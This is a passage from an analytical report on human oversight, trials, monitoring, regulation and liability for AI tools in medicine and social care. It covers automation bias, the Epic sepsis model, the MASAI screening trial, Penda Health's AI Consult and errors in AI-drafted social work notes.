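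People also defer to bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. However, faulty software can mislead far more people at once than a person can.

### When Allegheny's screeners had faulty scores

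The best evidence on the other side comes from an accident in Allegheny County's child protection hotline. A fault in the county's risk-scoring software caused some database searches to return zeros for families that had a history. Call screeners therefore saw some wrong scores, and neither they nor the county knew it at the time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the software's launch in which staff could choose whether to investigate.

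Screeners relied on more than the displayed score. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The fault also kept some children from getting the automatic flag for investigation that they should have had. Screeners sent about the same share of these children for investigation whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

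These choices seem to have been good. More than half of the children with underestimated scores of 11 to 15 whom screeners sent for investigation went on to receive services, compared with 15% of others with the same displayed scores. This evidence is imperfect because the same agency decided both whom to investigate and who received services, but its investigators didn't see the score.

Screeners were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software flagged for automatic investigation, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. So although they overruled 43% of the mistaken flags, much of that came from a general willingness to overrule flags, including correct ones. (A mistaken flag doesn't mean that an investigation was wrong, since the caller may have described something alarming.)

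Several differences could explain why these screeners did better than the doctors in Pakistan. The screeners had heard about the allegation from the caller, and they could open the county's records, which had the correct information even when the score was wrong. They didn't need to notice the error, because a screener who read that a family had four earlier referrals could decide to investigate without wondering why the score was only 12.

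The tool also gave the screeners only a number, whereas ChatGPT gives reasons. A doctor who reads a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis may start to see the case that way. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that explanations might have helped the screeners notice the fault, but might equally have discouraged them from opening the records.

The errors also differed in severity. Most of the scores were correct or nearly correct, whereas the researchers in Pakistan had planted serious errors. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the county had a tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

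The Allegheny result contradicts the claim that people can't correct software in real work, and Green mentions it as an exception. But the result doesn't transfer easily to transcription tools, because a screener can compare a score with separate records, while a social worker checking a draft often has only her memory unless she goes back to the recording.

### Losing the skill to check

Even experienced reviewers might soon lose their skill if they stop practising. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the live video. Doctors then examined some patients with the AI and others without it, depending on the date.

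The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres got the software. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

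One explanation is that doctors who got used to the marks on the screen searched less carefully when the marks weren't there. But the patients before and after were different people. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The study had no group of similar doctors who never used AI, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue or reverse. The decline is a warning worth testing further, in a study that includes centres without the software and measures each doctor several times.

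Even if the decline is real, patients could be better off overall if the software is always available and finds more extra adenomas than doctors miss through lost skill. The danger is greatest when a hospital relies on the doctors' own skill, for instance when the software fails or a doctor is supposed to check it. Social workers who only correct drafts may lose skill in a similar way, although the colonoscopy findings don't establish how large that effect would be.

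### What haste does to a thousand notes

Suppose a council's transcription tool produces 1,000 notes a month, and 50 of them contain a serious error. If social workers catch 70% of these, they correct 35 and leave 15 in people's records. If they are in a hurry and catch only 40%, they correct 20 and leave 30, twice as many as before, even though the software hasn't changed.

The table adds the time involved, assuming a careful check takes ten minutes and a hurried one takes two. All the figures are invented.

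| | Careful check | Hurried check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on 1,000 notes | 167 | 33 |
| Serious errors corrected | 35 | 20 |
| Serious errors left in records | 15 | 30 |

The careful check takes an extra 133 hours and catches 15 more errors, or about nine hours of a social worker's time per extra error caught. That is clearly worthwhile if the error could affect whether a child stays at home, but less clearly so for a note about a delivery of bath equipment. A council could sensibly ask for different amounts of checking for the two.

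When checking gets worse, the number of corrections falls from 35 to 20, and a manager who counts only corrections would think the software had improved. Worse checking can also cancel out a real improvement. If the supplier halves the number of serious errors to 25, but social workers relax and catch 40% of them instead of 70%, 15 errors still reach the records. The council has then paid for a better tool that saves staff some time but makes clients no safer.

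### Changing how people review

One possible remedy is to ask staff to make their own judgement before seeing the software's, and Green cites some experiments in which this helped. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested it with 70 American doctors in *From Tool to Teammate*. Some doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case, while others gave their own answers before consulting it. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

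The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as either group. Deferring to it was mostly a good strategy, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Chanda and colleagues' physicians always gave their own answer first, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first at least leaves a record of the professional's initial judgment, so an auditor can see when the software changed it.

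Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written, even though they had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. A professional who wants a second opinion should therefore wait until the AI has answered before entering her own.

The order of reading matters particularly at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. DBS says its barred lists include almost 100,000 people, and its guide to referrals describes many of its decisions as "very difficult and finely balanced". UKAuthority's *Disclosure and Barring Service outlines digital priorities* reports that the service planned to pilot AI in the first year of its 2025–28 strategy, partly to support operational decisions.

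An AI tool can support such decisions by summarising the case file. Suppose an employer refers a care worker for shouting at a resident. The file contains the employer's report, two witness statements and a long reply in which the care worker says she shouted because the resident was about to step in front of a car. A summary might spend four sentences on the allegation and then add that she "denies wrongdoing". Nothing in it is false, but a caseworker who reads it first may search the file for evidence of the shouting and treat the reply as an excuse. If he reads the file first, he can notice that the summary omits her reason for shouting.

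Reading every file first would use up much of the time that a summary saves. As a compromise, caseworkers could read the person's own reply before the summary, and a second caseworker could decide a random sample of cases without any summary. If decisions made with and without summaries differed in how often they barred people, or in the reasons given, the service would know that the summaries were influencing decisions. Public bodies can publish details of such tools under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and it would be useful to include the order in which staff read the material.

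Some transcription tools let the reader click on a sentence and hear the part of the recording it came from. This should make invented statements much easier to catch, since a worker can check a surprising claim in seconds. It helps less with omissions, because a missing remark has no sentence to click on. Chanda and colleagues' results also suggest that a link can falsely reassure someone who doesn't open it, or who hears a few words that seem to fit. Their physicians were reading medical sources, not listening to recordings, so councils should test directly whether audio links work.

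Warnings have some of the best experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were an average from three other language models. Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

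The gain is useful but could be quite small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The method also depends on other models detecting the error. If they all miss it, the doctor sees a green light next to bad advice, which might be worse than no light.

It is unclear whether giving reviewers protected time to check helps them catch more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Some reviewers may use extra time to find errors, and others to persuade themselves that the software was right. They still need enough time to read the document, and two minutes is too short for a ten-page assessment.

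An employer could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their everyday work. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays. A council could put 100 errors into drafts over several months, then remove the missed ones before the notes reached the case system. If social workers caught 40 of them, their catch rate would be about 40%, give or take roughly 10 points. If they also corrected 20 real errors over the same period, the council could estimate that the drafts had contained about 50 real errors and that 30 were still in people's records.

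The estimate would be wrong if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, so the council should copy them from mistakes the tool has made, including omissions. It should also tell staff about the exercise and not use it to rank them. Otherwise they may spend their time hunting for the planted errors, or lose trust in an employer that puts false statements into their notes.

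## Whether trials and monitoring find harm in time

By planting errors, an employer can learn how many mistakes get past its staff, but not whether those mistakes hurt anyone. To detect harm, supporters of staged rollout rely on trials before wide release and monitoring afterwards. Some tools have been carefully tested for years, while others reached hundreds of hospitals before any outsider had checked them.

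### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for patient records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation covering about 38,000 hospital stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. *Augmentation or erosion* also reports the model's area under the curve, which was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

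A silent trial would probably have exposed the problem within weeks. The Michigan hospital had roughly 240 cases of sepsis a month. If the model had run for one month with its alerts hidden from staff and flagged 80 of those cases, the hospital would have known its sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points. It could also have checked when each alert would have arrived. The model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a patient's score could rise after a doctor had already begun treatment, by which point an alert is of little use.

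A silent trial at one hospital would not have shown how well the model worked at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's area under the curve in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the best of these results could have been badly misled about how the model would perform on its own patients.

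In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The old version kept running silently for comparison. The new one did better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old.

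The sepsis model still needs a lot of local adjustment. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the cut-off at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's cut-off. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the cut-off there caught about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

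The study also shows why it is better to test a tool before staff use it. Researchers identified sepsis partly by whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates at the four sites had not changed after the switch, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

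### Five years of evidence on breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides much stronger support for gathering evidence in steps. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to screening with software that marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists.

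The first published analysis, in 2023, was a safety check on about 80,000 of the women. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but there was no sign that the software was causing radiologists to miss cancers. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and those using the software had 44% less reading to do.

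Results for all the women came out in 2025. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening method misses fewer dangerous ones. The software might have helped radiologists find extra slow-growing tumours while they overlooked some aggressive ones.

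Researchers testing AI-supported mammography screening had to wait for interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance that the trial must rule out an increase of more than 20%. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the software narrowly passed. The lower rate with the software could be due to chance.

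The MASAI trial screened more than 100,000 women, and the comparison was between about 82 interval cancers and 93. A pilot in one hospital would have been too small to answer the question. MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble).

Advocates of faster adoption can fairly argue that caution delays diagnoses. If the detection results hold elsewhere, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers annually with the software. If it had waited from the 2025 results to the 2026 ones, those cancers would have been found later, apart from any that were overdiagnosed. A reasonable compromise would have been to start expanding in 2025 in regions that could count their interval cancers, and to make full release depend on the final result. Expanding in 2021 would not have been reasonable, because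 nobody knew then whether detection would rise or fall.

### Penda Health's safety net

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' work during the visit. When an officer finishes typing in a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what is there. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can disagree with it.

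Penda had introduced an earlier version in February 2024 that gave advice only when officers asked for it. An internal audit of 100 cases found no unsafe answers, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so the company introduced the automatic version.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave that version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The trial covered almost 40,000 visits. The tool ran silently for the other officers, so researchers could see which warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

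In the main period, from March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Their visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

In February, the tool was live, but officers who had it left almost as many visits with an unresolved red warning as officers who couldn't see the warnings. Diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both results could easily be due to chance. When Penda's staff watched officers at work, they found that the system had become so slow that advice often arrived too late. Some officers were also writing up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others,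 and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits left with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

If Penda had stopped after a month, it would have concluded that the tool had very little effect. A later buyer could make the opposite mistake by installing the software without the coaching and expecting the March results.

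OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, employed several of the researchers and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors didn't know who had the tool, so OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the ratings. A bigger problem is that the doctors judged written records, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in their notes rather than their care. Pairs of doctors also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference wasn't clear. About six in ten patients didn't respond.

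Two patients died in cases that Penda's safety team reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group without the tool. AI Consult had produced several red warnings about the heart and lungs in the background, but the officer was not shown them. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen in the early weeks by an officer who did have the tool. The tool recommended giving oxygen, but red warnings didn't yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The reviewers thought that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

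These deaths are a serious problem for silent trials, because a hidden warning may be one that someone needs immediately. A weekly review of disagreements, which might be enough for chest X-rays, would be far too slow for an infant who is short of oxygen. In emergencies, a silent trial should either have someone watching the most serious warnings as they appear or be very short.

### The randomised trial that followed

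PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced a randomised trial of AI Consult in March 2025, while the first study was still running. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers included Alastair Denniston, who chaired Britain's commission on AI regulation, and several Penda employees.

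The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate changed to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool helped.

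The trial did confirm that officers with the tool kept better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary use than the weeks of heavy coaching in March.

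Agweyu and colleagues found no harm linked to the tool, but they caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions. The trial would also miss some benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the baby home, the baby might have had no problems within 14 days, and the trial would have counted the case as a success.

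A health service can defend keeping AI Consult on this evidence. It cost about four cents per patient, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and nobody has found that it harms people. But the trial did not show that it made patients healthier. Judging by the 2025 study and the trial, AI Consult would pass a gate that required fewer errors in the records but fail one that required better health, so the decision depends heavily on what the gate measures.

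### How to monitor a tool after release

Monitoring starts with choosing outcomes that reflect what the tool is supposed to do for people. Satisfaction is easy to measure but can mislead. In Penda's first study, 7.9% of patients who had been given inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Apparently some patients were satisfied because they had received the antibiotics they wanted.

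The hospital then has to find out each patient's true diagnosis. A patient flagged by the chest X-ray tool may be scanned and diagnosed within weeks. A patient whose cancer the tool misses may not be diagnosed for a year, possibly at another hospital, so the first hospital needs a link to a national cancer register. If it checks only flagged patients, it can calculate the positive predictive value but not how many cancers the tool missed.

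One solution is to examine a random sample of the people the tool did not flag, though this works poorly when the condition is rare. In the invented example of 10,000 child protection referrals, the tool missed 40 cases among the 8,860 referrals it did not flag. An agency that carefully reviewed 500 of these unflagged referrals would expect to find about two missed cases. The next month it might find none or five by chance, even if nothing had changed.

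Some signals arrive much sooner. The hospital can see the same day that the tool has begun flagging twice as many images, or that one scanner's images keep failing to load. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning, and learned within a month that officers were ignoring the tool. But that measure shows whether staff follow the tool's advice, so it would look excellent even if they were following bad advice. Penda had some reason to trust it, because doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended green. The measure still needs to be checked regularly against doctors' judgements, especially when officers know that managers are comparing their scores.

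The hospital should repeat its calculations for different groups of patients and each make of scanner, because the average can stay stable while the tool gets worse for a minority. It also has to decide in advance what result will trigger action. A threshold that is too sensitive will cause frequent false alarms. If a hospital tests a tool every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slower to investigate the next alarm. Statisticians can set stricter limits for repeated checks, but the hospital will then take longer to notice real problems.

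The response to an alarm should depend on the likely harm. The hospital might change the cut-off if the tool has started to miss cases, or stop using it on one scanner. If patients may be in danger and nobody can explain why, the hospital should pause the tool before investigating. It can withdraw the tool permanently if the maker can't fix the fault. These steps assume that staff can still work without the software, which the four health systems in the sepsis study evidently found difficult.

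### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots account for chance variation in the results. The hospital therefore needs about 110 confirmed cases of the disease, however many healthy people it screens. At 20 confirmed cases a month, that takes five and a half months. The table compares this with smaller and larger drops.

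| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month | Extra cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 420 | 21 months | 21 |
| 70% | About 110 | 5½ months | 11 |
| 60% | About 30 | 6 weeks | 6 |

A dramatic failure shows up fairly quickly, but a small decline can do more damage in total because it goes unnoticed for longer. The times in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that the hospital learns the correct diagnosis immediately. If a diagnosis takes three months to confirm, the tool will miss about 17 extra cases, instead of 11, before anyone detects the fall to 70%. And if the decline affects only a group that accounts for a fifth of cases, the hospital will need more than two years to collect 110 cases from that group.

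Hospitals can find a fault much sooner, and with fewer missed cases, by combining their data. If ten similar hospitals use the same tool and its sensitivity falls to 70% in all of them, together they will reach 110 cases in under three weeks, after about 11 extra misses. Monitoring separately, they would take five and a half months and miss about 110 extra cases between them. But a fault at just one hospital could go unnoticed in the combined figure, because a 10-point fall there would lower the average by only one point, so they need to check both the combined figure and each hospital's own.

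A rollout stage defined as "six months at three hospitals" may produce far too few cases to reveal a problem. It would be better to end the stage after a set number of confirmed cases, however long that takes.

### What regulators require

Britain's commission recommended predetermined change control plans, which set out a product's updates in advance. In the United States, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve these plans at the end of 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A company might plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners, and promise to release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a separate set of images. If the company follows the plan, it can release the new version without another application. A change outside the plan may need new approval.

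This is a good way to control updates, but it addresses only one source of drift. If a hospital's patients change while the software stays the same, the plan may never apply, and someone at the hospital still has to notice the drift.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Article 73 generally gives suppliers 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices mostly follow the EU's separate rules for reporting incidents.

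The EU AI Act doesn't specify how many cases a supplier must examine or how large a fall in accuracy should trigger action. A supplier could therefore have a compliant plan that takes two years to detect a serious fall. The deadline for reporting an injury also depends on somebody linking it to the software. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, and they don't apply to a British council that buys a tool for use in Britain.

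### Why it is harder in social care

Social care has few tests as conclusive as a biopsy, which can usually settle whether a patient had cancer. If a council places a child with foster carers and the child does well, one expert may conclude that the removal was right and another that the parents could have coped with more help.

The tool can also determine which harms the agency discovers. Suppose 100 children a year are in serious danger and a screening tool flags 80 of them. Investigators visit those 80 and confirm the danger. Of the 20 the tool missed, the agency learns of five through a later injury or another call, and never learns about the other 15. In its records, the tool will have caught 80 of 85 known cases, or 94%.

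If the tool gets worse and flags only 70 of every 100 cases, and a quarter of the missed cases still come to light, the recorded sensitivity will be about 90%. That is a fall of about 4 points, when the real fall is 10. To detect it with the same statistical test, the agency would need about 280 known cases, which would take more than three and a half years to collect.

Better data, such as the hospital records used in the Colorado trial of risk scores, can reduce this problem. An agency could also ask an experienced screener to review a random sample of closed calls without seeing the score or the original decision. This could show whether the tool had led staff to close calls they would once have investigated, though not what happened in each home. Visiting a random sample of unflagged families would produce better evidence, but it would subject parents to investigation without grounds.

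Transcription tools are easier to monitor, because a reviewer can compare the note with the recording. The council must decide what counts as a serious error. It must also keep the recording long enough for this check, which may conflict with promises to delete recordings quickly.

### What councils can do now

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws on discussions the Social Care Institute for Excellence held in summer 2026 with four suppliers and two other organisations, and at a meeting of 54 people from councils and elsewhere in the sector. Participants said they could measure time savings fairly easily but found it harder to show effects on independence, fairness or whether someone avoided a crisis. They wanted councils to check both the transcript and the summary for accuracy, important omissions, bias and disrespectful language.

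Several contributors, including suppliers, discouraged long pilots with no clear aim and preferred short tests with a defined outcome and an agreed method of evaluation. Short tests can show whether staff can use a tool or whether it saves a lot of time, but they are poor at finding uncommon errors. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to want pilots to end soon.

The briefing's list of unresolved questions includes what evidence a council needs before it moves from a pilot to wider use. Staged rollout depends on an answer, and councils are already expanding their use without an agreed one. (The briefing is a record of discussions, not a survey, so some councils may have developed good standards of their own.)

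Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes meetings held for the Department for Education between June and October with hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. Participants concluded that they needed to rethink quality assurance now that AI was part of the work. The final session looked at how some authorities were already doing this, and the project has produced a training framework with five suggested sessions. Training may help staff recognise bad notes, but someone still has to track how many there are.

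Even a small audit could help a council detect a rise in serious errors. Suppose 5% of its AI-written notes contain a serious error, and the rate doubles to 10%. The same kind of test would need about 150 notes to detect the change. A council that compared 20 notes a month with their recordings, at about an hour each, would take seven and a half months to check that many. The Local Government Association's survey found about 46 councils using Magic Notes for children's services. If each audited 20 notes a month and they shared the results, they would have 150 in about five days.

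Councils do not yet seem to have a shared system for reporting problems with AI tools. Lacey reports that the routes for passing concerns beyond a single council are inconsistent, and that getting support sometimes depends on chance connections. One council could discover that a tool records suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed, while its neighbour keeps using it without knowing this. A national body could collect audit results cheaply if councils used the same definition of a serious error.

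Supplier updates make all these calculations harder. A supplier can replace the language model behind a transcription tool overnight, and social workers may notice only that the notes read a little differently. If the model changes every three months, a council auditing 20 notes a month will have only 60 from each version, too few to tell whether the latest one is worse. Sharing audits between councils is faster, but suppliers also adapt templates for individual councils, so two councils using the same product may get different kinds of notes.

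Councils could deal with much of this in their contracts by requiring notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and a version number on every note. They could also keep a fixed set of recordings, perhaps 50 mock visits performed by actors, and run them through each new version before staff receive it. They would then see any new errors the same day, without having to store clients' private conversations.

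Refusing updates would not be safe either. In August 2025, three years after Epic released a better sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

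## Who is responsible, and how a person can appeal

Monitoring often reveals a fault only after it has affected someone. That person needs somebody to correct the decision and pay for any harm it caused. People disagree about who should pay, partly because the answer affects how careful everyone is beforehand. The supplier has less reason to improve the software if the professional who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for every error in it, but the professional has less reason to read the note if the supplier is responsible instead.

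Suppose careful checking still lets 15 serious errors a month into a council's records, or 180 a year, and each costs £2,000 to put right. The supplier could halve the errors by spending £500,000 a year. One council would save only £180,000, so it wouldn't fund the work alone. Forty such councils would save £7.2 million between them, but the supplier has little reason to act while councils pay for its mistakes. Making the supplier pay for every error would give it a reason to act, but a council could then save staff time by checking hurriedly at the supplier's expense.

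A contract could divide the cost of errors. The supplier would pay when errors in its drafts exceeded an agreed rate, and the council would pay for errors its staff should have caught. Someone would have to measure how often the drafts contain errors and how often staff miss them, which few councils do.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

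One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

Case studies like this can't show how often people take the blame unfairly, but some of the same conditions exist in social work. CASCAIDr describes transcription tools that require a worker's sign-off before anything moves forward, and workers who skim drafts under extreme time pressure. Workers usually don't choose the software or their caseload. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions"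 for errors in these notes.

Social Work England can warn, suspend or strike off a social worker, but it has no such power over the supplier or the council. A complaint to the regulator therefore focuses on the individual even when the cause lies elsewhere. A worker who had an hour to check a court report but pasted it in unread deserves more blame than one who had 40 notes to approve by five o'clock. A fair disciplinary panel would ask how much time and training the worker had, and whether she could have refused to use the tool.

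### One wrong sentence, from supplier to court

A mother in England tells a social worker, "I'd never leave him with my brother when he's been drinking." The software writes in its draft that she leaves her son with her brother when he has been drinking. The social worker misses the error, and eight months later a colleague copies the sentence into a statement for the family court.

The supplier's clearest duties are in its contract with the council, and the mother is not a party to that contract. She could try to sue the supplier for negligence. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how English law might treat such a claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published it in July. It isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find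 it persuasive.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that negligence claims are more likely to succeed against the companies that build applications on those models, and the organisations that use them, unless contracts shift the risk. A transcription company may owe a council money for a model's mistake and be unable to recover it from the model's developer.

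The mother probably can't rely on product liability either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for defective products even if nobody was careless, but it covers only death, injury and damage to property, not a false sentence in a file. It is also doubtful whether software on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission plans to review that definition, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

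The council has firmer duties. It decides why and how to use the mother's information, so data protection law requires it to take reasonable steps to keep the record accurate, and she can claim compensation for distress if it breaks that law. It must also respect her family life under the Human Rights Act 1998. An ordinary negligence claim would be harder. In 2005 the House of Lords held that doctors investigating suspected abuse owed no duty of care to the parents they suspected, because such a duty could conflict with protecting the child. The same reasoning makes it difficult for parents to sue over a social worker's investigation.

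The first social worker owes her regulator and her employer an accurate record. The colleague who writes the court statement has a further duty, because she signs a declaration that she believes its contents are true. She could be in contempt of court if she made a false statement without honestly believing it. If she trusted the file and it was wrong, she has probably not committed contempt, though the mother's barrister may still press her about the error in cross-examination.

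The court must decide whether the council has proved its allegations on the balance of probabilities. A sentence in a file is admissible, but the judge can give it little weight if the mother denies it and nobody who was in the room can confirm it. If the judge gets it wrong, the remedy is an appeal, since nobody can sue a judge for negligence.

The court is the mother's best protection, because she gets a publicly funded lawyer in care proceedings whatever her income. But the sentence has already been in the file for eight months. It may have influenced a child protection plan or made a school wary of her, and most families who deal with social workers never have a judge examine their records.

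### When a hospital's tool is wrong

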